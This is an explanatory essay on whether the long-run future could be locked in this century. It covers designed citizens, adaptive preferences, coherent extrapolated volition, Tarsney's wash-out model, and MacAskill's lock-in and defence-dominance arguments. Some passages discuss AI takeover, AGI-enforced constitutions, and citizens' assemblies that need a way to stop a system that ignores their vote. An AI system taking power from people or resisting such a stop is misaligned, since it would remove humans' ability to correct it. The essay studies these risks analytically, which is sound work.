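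Two novels are the usual models for a society that lasts but is bad for its people. In George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), the Party watches its members through two-way screens and tortures those who dissent. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), the World State grows people in bottles, conditions each caste to like its work, and hands out a drug called soma for any remaining unhappiness. Huxley wrote to Orwell in 1949 that he doubted rule by brute force could go on indefinitely, and that he expected rulers to find conditioning infants and using hypnosis more effective than clubs and prisons.

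The two states overlap in some ways. Orwell's Party also wants belief, and by the end of the novel the hero loves Big Brother. The Party leaves the proles, about 85% of the population, mostly to low-quality entertainment. The World State still has police, and people who think too independently are exiled to islands. But it spends far less effort on suppressing resistance, because few of its citizens want anything it doesn't provide.

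*Brave New World* is a counterexample to the optimistic argument. Its rulers understand people very well and reliably give them what they want, but they choose those wants to suit the state. They also damage lower-caste embryos to limit their intelligence, so that the workers they become won't be bored by simple work.

A real system could combine both methods. The philosopher Chris Bertram, who fears an endless tyranny, wrote in *Into the darkness?* (2026) that most people have happily given up their privacy in exchange for algorithms that satisfy their wants better. A government could later use the same data to catch dissidents. If someone hid a refugee in the basement, the household's smart meters might reveal it. People who enjoy the convenience have little reason to object to the surveillance until they need to hide something.

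MacAskill's dictatorship of designed citizens would not need terror. In his Forethought essay, he contrasts it with the dystopias most people imagine, such as Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*, in which many subjects secretly hate the regime. In Ord's terms, it would be a desired dystopia, if it were a dystopia at all.

### Whether their approval would count

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick gave a reason to doubt that contentment is enough. He imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Someone floating in a tank would believe he was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not merely feel as if they do.

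Some of this reluctance may come from attachment to the life people already have. In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had been in such a machine all along and could now leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, almost half chose to stay. So people seem to care about reality, but not always more than they care about the life they know.

The experience machine also doesn't quite fit MacAskill's designed citizens, because they aren't deceived. If they want to serve their ruler, they do serve him in the real world, so a critic has to find fault with what they want.

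The literature on "adaptive preferences" tries to do this. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox stops wanting the grapes only because he can't get them. Elster contrasts this with deliberately training oneself to want what one can have, as a Stoic or a Buddhist might. He suggests that a want is not just an adjustment to necessity if the person was free to do otherwise.

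The economist Amartya Sen worried about people who get used to deprivation. A survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, found that 48.5% of widowers but 2.5% of widows described their health as ill or indifferent, although widows were generally a very deprived group. A government that relied on these answers to allocate medical care would have favoured the widowers. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who showed no anger about lacking clean water until a government programme led them to see it as something they could change.

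Sen and Nussbaum respond by looking at what people are able to do and be. Nussbaum lists capabilities she thinks every society should secure, including bodily health, practical reason and control over one's environment. By this standard, the World State fails its lower castes by stunting their minds, however cheerful they are. A critic can object that the list imposes an outsider's ideals. This is a real danger, because people who seem to accept a bad situation may be making a sensible choice among poor options. But securing a capability doesn't force anyone to use it, so a woman who gains the ability to leave her husband can still choose to stay.

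Designed citizens are harder to assess than the fox or the widows. Franklin and colleagues distinguish permissible changes of preference from manipulation, and discuss people's preferences about how their preferences should change, but designed citizens had no earlier preferences for a change to violate. Genes, parents and schools cause everyone's wants, so an outside cause is not enough to make designed wants objectionable. However, most parents cannot choose a child's beliefs precisely, and most children meet people who disagree with their parents.

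One could tell the citizens how their preferences arose, give them the means to change those preferences, and ask again whether they approve. Their continued approval would be more convincing, although a thorough designer could also have made them approve of having been designed.

One reason to care about approval is that it can be evidence that a society is good. Suppose people in a free country would approve of a good government 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time. One person's approval then multiplies the odds that the government is good by four. If designed citizens approve 99% of the time whether the government is good or bad, their approval leaves the odds unchanged and provides no evidence either way.

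Approval might also be part of what makes a life good, wherever it comes from. Someone who believes that welfare consists entirely in satisfied desires could accept the designed society as good for its members, but might still criticise the rulers for creating these people instead of others who would have had better lives. Most people probably think that getting what one wants matters, but that some wants are bad ones to have. They would consider the designed citizens better off than Orwell's victims but worse off than they could have been.

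### Stability and moral progress

A lasting system could also protect good values. A constitution that prevented slavery, torture and genocide for a million years would spare an enormous number of people. Values that are free to change don't necessarily improve. The twentieth century, for example, included both the spread of women's suffrage and the Holocaust.

Suppose a humane order is worth 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, and that if people leave it open to change, it will eventually either improve to 90 or decline to 10. If the chance of improvement is *p*, leaving it open is worth 90*p* + 10(1 − *p*) on average, which exceeds 60 only if *p* is above 62.5%. So even someone who thinks improvement is more likely than decline could reasonably prefer to freeze a good order. But the calculation assumes that the person knows how good the order is.

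The philosopher Evan Williams gave reasons to doubt this in "The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe" (2015). Nearly every past society committed serious wrongs that most of its members did not recognise, and it would be surprising if the present one were the exception. Present society could also be mistaken about many things, including animals, prisons, foreigners, future generations or something nobody has thought of. If there are 15 independent possibilities, each with a 5% chance of being a real catastrophe, the chance that at least one is real is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%.

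The possibilities may not be independent, since a single mistake about whose interests count could produce several of them. But the argument doesn't require anyone to know which practice is wrong. Williams concludes that societies should put effort into discovering their errors and stay flexible enough to correct them. A permanent constitution would remove that flexibility and enforce undiscovered wrongs along with the rights it was meant to protect.

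A system that shapes people's wants would be even worse at finding its errors. Enslaved people and women without the vote helped others see that their treatment was wrong by objecting to it. A population designed to be content would not complain, and a visiting investigator would find only satisfied people. If the victims were animals or digital minds, they might be unable to complain in any case, so their protection would depend on citizens willing to question popular practices.

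### Taking on the ability to revise values

These problems would be less serious if a system took on people's ability to change their minds as well as their present values. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version of this in 2004, called "coherent extrapolated volition". An AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be, and would act where those wishes agreed.

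In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box B respects what he wants better than giving him box A. Larger questions are harder because the AI might be unable to predict what people would conclude, their conclusions might conflict, or the conclusions might be so far from present opinion that nobody alive would recognise them. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to do less when it was uncertain or people disagreed. He also saw the process as a starting point that could replace itself with something better.

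This would address the problem of momentary wants, since someone who thought carefully might not choose to scroll all night. But the result depends on whose wishes the AI starts from. If a government had already designed its citizens to love it, the AI might conclude that they would love the government even more if they knew more. Starting with the people alive before the system could shape what people want would avoid this, but it would permanently favor that generation's wishes. People might also reach different conclusions depending on which arguments they heard first, and nobody knows how much everyone would still agree on.

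In Ord's Long Reflection, people would do the thinking themselves once existential risk was low, and would put off irreversible choices until they had finished. The discussion could take centuries, during which people would go on with their ordinary lives. Because they would hear and answer one another's arguments, they could object along the way, unlike the subjects of a simulation.

Hanson has objected that such a period would require a powerful world government to hold back competition and change. That government would probably be reluctant to give up power, and the elites who ran the discussion might mistake their own agreement for wisdom. MacAskill acknowledges part of the difficulty in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), where he describes a "lock-in paradox" in which people may need to lock in some institutions, such as free speech, to prevent a more complete lock-in of values.

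The protected institutions would have to leave people with real influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes this as the practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. A citizens' assembly that met every year but relied entirely on the system for information, advice and enforcement would have this influence formally but not in practice. The assembly would need sources of information that the system didn't control and a way to stop the system if it ignored a vote. A system with those limits would be easier to overthrow, so its founders would have to give up some stability to keep it open to correction.

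## Whether the long-run future could be settled this century

Even if a lasting system is possible, it may not depend on anything people do today. If present choices have no predictable effect on which values last, nobody alive now can do much to improve the outcome. Even some longtermists believe that, apart from changing the risk of human extinction, almost nothing people do affects the very distant future.

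### Why most effects fade

They argue that later events erase the effects of earlier ones. A king who founds a school in 1300 may change hundreds of lives, but by 1800 the school may have burned down, or a neighbouring town may have built a better one. Such effects are also hard to predict. The philosopher G. E. Moore wrote in 1903 that nobody choosing rationally would rely on a forecast of more than a few centuries. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later found that the accuracy of experts' political predictions fell toward chance for events about five years ahead.

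Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023) examines this objection. Tarsney points out that the predictions in Tetlock's data were less accurate the further ahead they reached, but stayed significantly better than chance. He knows of no collection of forecasts that look more than a century ahead, so there is hardly any direct evidence about how well people can predict on that scale.

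Some effects last a very long time but don't matter to anyone. For example, someone who buries a corrosion-resistant object deep underground can be fairly confident that it will still be there in a million years. An important change can fail to make a lasting difference because it would have happened later anyway. If a country adopts a bill of rights in 2050 but would otherwise have adopted the same one in 2100, the difference lasts only fifty years, even if the bill of rights lasts for ever.

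In his Forethought essay, MacAskill argues that extinction is less of an exception than it seems. An extinct species doesn't return, while a surviving one might have millions of years ahead of it, but another civilisation could take humanity's place. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives about even odds that aliens would settle this part of the universe. If both chances are one half, the probability that nobody replaces humanity is 25%, so preventing extinction is worth about 75% less than it first appears, provided the replacements would be as good as humans.

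A takeover by AI is even harder to reconcile with the wash-out objection. The AIs would probably build a civilisation of their own, so anyone who wants to prevent a takeover for the sake of the distant future must think that this civilisation would be worse than a human one. MacAskill asks why people should feel able to judge that but not whether the United States or China would be the better global hegemon. One could answer that human governments resemble one another far more than they resemble AIs, but he replies that futures under human control probably still differ enormously in value.

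### A model of fading effects

Tarsney's model compares two ways for a philanthropist to spend $1 million. Health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life, which he counts as one unit of value. Research on preventing human extinction would produce a benefit worth

p × ∫ [vₑ + vₛ × n(s(t − tₗ))] × e^(−rt) dt

where the integral adds up the value of every year from t = 0 to t = t_f. The symbols have these meanings:

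| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| t | Years since the start of the "far future", 1,000 years from now | Runs from 0 to t_f |
| p | Increase in the chance that civilisation survives until then | 2 in 100 trillion |
| vₑ | Value per year of having a civilisation on Earth | 600,000 units |
| vₛ | Value per year of each other star that people settle | 30,000 units |
| n | Number of stars within a given distance of Earth | About 200 billion in the Milky Way |
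| s | Speed at which settlement spreads | A tenth of the speed of light |
| tₗ | When settlement begins | 0 |
| t_f | When the universe can no longer support life | 100 trillion years |
| r | Expected number of cancelling events per year | Unknown |

To estimate p, Tarsney assumes that if all of humanity worked only on surviving for 1,000 years, it could raise its chance of doing so by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so Tarsney credits it with two trillionths of a percentage point.

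The term e^(−rt), which represents washing out, is the probability that no cancelling event has happened by time t. Tarsney calls these "exogenous nullifying events". A later catastrophe can destroy civilisation even if the money saves it from an earlier one. Or, if the money is not spent and civilisation ends, another species or an alien civilisation can take its place. After either kind of event, it no longer matters whether humanity survived the first 1,000 years.

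The same reasoning applies to a dictatorship. If people prevent one this century, a similar one might arise later, or a revolution might have overthrown the one they prevented. Either way, the world eventually ends up as it would have without their efforts.

The table gives the model's results for different rates of cancelling events. A value above 1 means the research is a better use of the money than the health programmes.

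| Cancelling events | Chance that the effect lasts 10,000 years | Value if people settle other stars | Value if they never do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per 1,000 years | 0.005% | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| One per 10,000 years | 37% | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| One per 100,000 years | 90% | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| One per million years | 99% | 47 million | 0.01 |

If people settle other stars, the research is better as long as r is below about 0.000135, or one cancelling event every 7,400 years. Between the second and third rows, a tenfold fall in r makes the research 10,000 times as valuable, because its effect lasts ten times as long and reaches a volume of space a thousand times as large. If people stay in the solar system, the formula reduces to roughly p × vₑ/r, and the research is better only if cancelling events are more than 80 million years apart.

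According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, Tarsney deliberately chose assumptions unfavourable to longtermism. Even without settlement of other stars, the research would be better if the $1 million raised the chance of survival by one in ten billion, the solar system eventually supported a hundred times as much value as it does today, and cancelling events came less often than about once every 170 years.

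Nobody knows the right value of r, but uncertainty about it strengthens the longtermist's case. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that people will settle space and, if they do, a one in a thousand chance that cancelling events are as rare as one per million years. A one in a million chance of 47 million units is worth 47 units on average, far more than the health programmes. Tarsney is uneasy about this result because it implies that people should choose the research even if it will almost certainly achieve nothing. Some philosophers doubt that anyone should follow expected value that far.

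The model is less favourable to attempts to improve institutions or values. Tarsney suspects that r is higher for them than for extinction, because later generations can undo a reform or achieve it themselves. He also worries that civilisation might last but keep moving between good and bad governments or moral norms, in which case the expected value of its survival could be close to zero. Lock-in would prevent both problems, since it would keep values from changing and bring r for a constitution or a ruling creed much closer to r for extinction.

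### Why this century might be different

MacAskill argues that such lock-in could happen soon. To answer the wash-out objection, he needs examples of persistent path-dependence, meaning effects that are avoidable, extremely long-lasting and predictably good or bad. Hardly anything in history has lasted long enough to qualify. He replies that constant change in the past doesn't imply constant change in the future, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in a slot.

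The analogy shows only that a changing system can settle. Weather has been changing for billions of years and shows no sign of settling. The argument therefore depends on identifying developments that would end particular causes of change. MacAskill's candidates include an AGI-enforced constitution, rulers who never die, the approach of technological maturity, and two that concern the balance of power.

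One reason the long-run future could be settled this century is that power may become concentrated. Companies, countries and ideologies change partly because they compete, and a world government or global hegemon would have no competitor. MacAskill expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, to favour a single country or alliance because a small lead could become decisive. Suppose one country is six months ahead of another. If AI capability doubles every year, the leader's systems are about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If it doubles every month, the same six-month lead makes them 64 times as capable.

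A global dictator could give up power or think carefully about what to do with it, so concentrated power wouldn't fix one particular future. MacAskill considers both unlikely. A dictator can avoid everyone who disagrees with him, and people with sadistic or psychopathic traits are more likely than others to seize that much power. Who ruled would clearly matter if the ruler enjoyed torturing his enemies.

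The other possibility is "defence-dominance", a situation in which holding territory is much easier and takes far fewer resources than conquering it. Weak countries could then defend their land against strong ones, and borders would stop changing through conquest. This could keep power divided indefinitely, without a world government or even much agreement.

If people settle space and defenders can hold each star system against any attacker, the first allocation of star systems might largely determine who controls them for the rest of time. MacAskill estimates that the sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft, at close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Each spacecraft could carry an AGI and tiny robots that would build an industrial base on arrival.

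Under a rule of "finders keepers", whichever groups were most powerful when settlement began would get nearly everything. An auction would favour whoever was richest then. Owners might later sell or give away some of their stars, but they would start from that allocation. So a committee that wrote the rules in a single year could have an extremely persistent effect without intending to lock in anything.

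No one yet knows whether star systems would be easy to defend. Distance would make it hard to supply an invasion, but an object arriving at nearly the speed of light would carry enormous energy and give little warning. An attacker might therefore be able to destroy a settlement it couldn't capture. Threats of destruction could then force owners to give up territory, in which case the first allocation would matter less.

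### From ten years of rule to permanent rule

A government may become impossible to remove long before it has the technology for permanent rule. This could happen if it reaches MacAskill's lock-in escape velocity, using its first ten years in power to secure the next 20, and so on.

He attaches no probabilities to these periods, but whether they can add up to permanent rule depends on how the risk changes. Suppose the government has a 10% chance of falling in the first period and halves that chance each time. Its chance of never falling is

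0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81

or about 81%. If the chance stays at 10% in every period, the product keeps shrinking toward zero, so the government is certain to fall eventually, even though each period is twice as long as the last.

A government can be certain to fall eventually even if its risk of failure keeps declining. This is true if, for example, the risk is 10% in the first period, 5% in the second, 3.3% in the third, and so on, with the original 10% divided by the number of the period. To have any chance of lasting forever, the government needs its risks to shrink fast enough that they add up to a finite total. But even under the slower decline, it would have about a 70% chance of lasting more than a million years, so the certainty of its eventual fall would be little comfort to the people living under it.

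The example with an 81% chance also requires more improvement than it seems to. Because each period is twice as long as the one before, halving the risk per period means dividing the risk per year by about four. The yearly risk would have to fall from about 1% in the first decade to 0.26% over the next 20 years and 0.06% over the 40 after that. The example illustrates what escape velocity requires and doesn't estimate how likely a government is to reach it. No government has shown that it can keep improving like this.

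MacAskill thinks that someone may be able to start the process of lock-in today. The founders of the United States might have started it already, since some of their liberal values have lasted about 250 years in modified form. If the United States won a race to build superintelligence and then created AGI-enforced institutions based on those values, the founders would have influenced the very distant future. But they couldn't have foreseen the long series of events this would require, so it is a better example of lasting influence than of predictable influence.

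### What the published estimates measure

Several writers have put numbers on how likely the future is to become fixed or totalitarian, but they are estimating different things.

| Estimate | What it measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill (2025) | Fall this century in the expected variance of the future's value | About a third |
| Caplan (2008) | Chance that a world totalitarian government emerges within 1,000 years and lasts at least 1,000 years | 5% |
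| 80,000 Hours | Chance of stable totalitarianism | Below 1% |
| The same assessment, as Althaus reports it | Chance that a totalitarian regime controls the world indefinitely | About 1 in 30,000 |

MacAskill's figure concerns variance, which measures how widely the possible values of the future are spread, and is not the probability of lock-in. Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, so the variance is 2,500. If events this century have a one in three chance of completely settling which it is, and otherwise reveal nothing, the expected variance falls by a third. It also falls by a third if events are certain to change the odds from 50:50 to about 79:21 in one direction or the other, which would not be complete lock-in.

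Changes for the better also contribute to the fall in variance, for example when an event makes a good future nearly certain. MacAskill expects most of the fall to come from causes other than human extinction or AI taking power from people. He therefore attributes more than a sixth of the present variance to matters such as who holds power and how people allocate space.

Caplan's estimate, which Econlib quotes from his chapter, covers a much longer period but a narrower outcome. For example, a totalitarian world government that began in 2900 and fell in 3950 would count. In the chapter, he lowers the estimate to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't decrease over the next thousand years, and raises it to 25% if only one country remains.

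In *Why Orwell would hate AI* (80,000 Hours, 2024), Stephen Clare considers totalitarian rule that never ends. He notes that even the most successful totalitarian regimes have rarely lasted more than a few decades. He gives a totalitarian regime that controls the world only a 1% chance of lasting for ever, and his calculation implies about a 0.3% chance of one gaining control in the first place.

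The 1% chance of the regime lasting for ever is hard to reconcile with the arguments of Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman if the regime has loyal AGI. Changing it to 50% would raise the overall probability from about 1 in 30,000 to about 1 in 670, which is still small because Clare thinks a totalitarian regime is very unlikely to gain control of the world.

In a short EA Forum post, David Althaus puts a considerably higher probability, though no number, on a totalitarian regime controlling a non-trivial fraction of humanity's future. He admits he hasn't thought about it much. A regime that kept a tenth of all settled space forever would fit his description but not Clare's. A lasting dictatorship whose subjects were so loyal that it didn't need totalitarian methods would fit neither, although it could contribute to the fall in variance that MacAskill expects.

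### Reasons to expect the future to stay open

Rivals are the most obvious obstacle to a single lasting order. Clare argues that most countries have a strong incentive to stop a stable totalitarian superpower from emerging, though Althaus doubts this. Even countries that share this incentive may not cooperate, since each may prefer to leave resistance to the others. They would have to act before the leading country pulled far ahead, and during an intelligence explosion they might have only months.

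If several powers last, their competition could keep changing the world. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of MacAskill's essay, asks whether natural selection would continue among immortal rulers and AI institutions with conflicting values. If 99 of 100 powers want only to keep what they have, and one wants to expand into unclaimed space, that one could eventually control most of the universe, even though no power's values had changed. The expansion would stop once every star had an owner, but only if defence had the advantage. The winner's values might still be fairly predictable from the start, since selection favours powers that want to expand.

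Leaders may also not want permanent control. George Washington gave up the presidency after two terms, and a committed democrat wants her party to leave office when it loses an election. MacAskill replies that people can pursue almost any aim better if they keep power, and that leaders who could live indefinitely would also have selfish reasons to stay. They might even think it reckless not to lock in their values if fascists could take over later. His historical examples include the Albigensian Crusade of 1209–1229, in which Pope Innocent III's forces killed about 200,000 Cathars. This unorthodox Christian sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350.

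These examples show that rulers often try to eliminate rivals, which is a less ambitious goal than controlling the next million years. But if many leaders have the opportunity, lock-in can happen even when most decline it. If each of 14 leaders independently has a 5% chance of trying and succeeding, the chance that at least one does is about 51%.

Moral convergence would weaken the argument in a different way. If any society that thought for long enough would come to the same values, those values would settle the long-run future, and it might not matter much who gained power this century. Suppose an American and a Chinese hegemon would both reach those values within 500 years. The difference between them could be very important to people living during that time, but it would be negligible over a million years.

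Convergence requires the winner to keep thinking and listening, and a dictator who avoids criticism or a zealot who makes himself certain of his religion would do neither. It also requires that people who reason well eventually agree. Convergence is therefore a better reason to expect that it won't matter who wins when both sides are open societies than when one is closed.

Values might settle even if nobody tries to fix them in place. Values and institutions change partly because technology, economies and populations change. If these changed very rapidly for a few decades and then hardly at all, values might change more slowly too. But values can also change without much technological change. Christianity grew from a small sect to the official religion of the Roman Empire in about 350 years, during which farming, transport and weapons changed relatively little.

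Much of the argument that the long-run future could be settled within a lifetime depends on forecasts about AI. In 2025, MacAskill cited forecasts on the website Metaculus that gave a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 and 90% by 2100, and in the Forethought summary he put the chance that an intelligence explosion would start within ten years at more than one in three. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions gave October 2032 as the forecast date for the first general AI system.

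Even if these forecasts are right, AGI alone wouldn't settle the future. Three further steps might follow: AGI causes an intelligence explosion, one power becomes dominant, and that power permanently fixes its values. If AGI has a 90% chance of arriving this century and each further step has an even chance, the chance of all four is about 11%. Space settlement or treaties between lasting powers could also settle the future, so the total could be higher. Slower progress in AI would make lock-in by a single dominant power less likely, because rivals would have more time to catch up or agree on limits.
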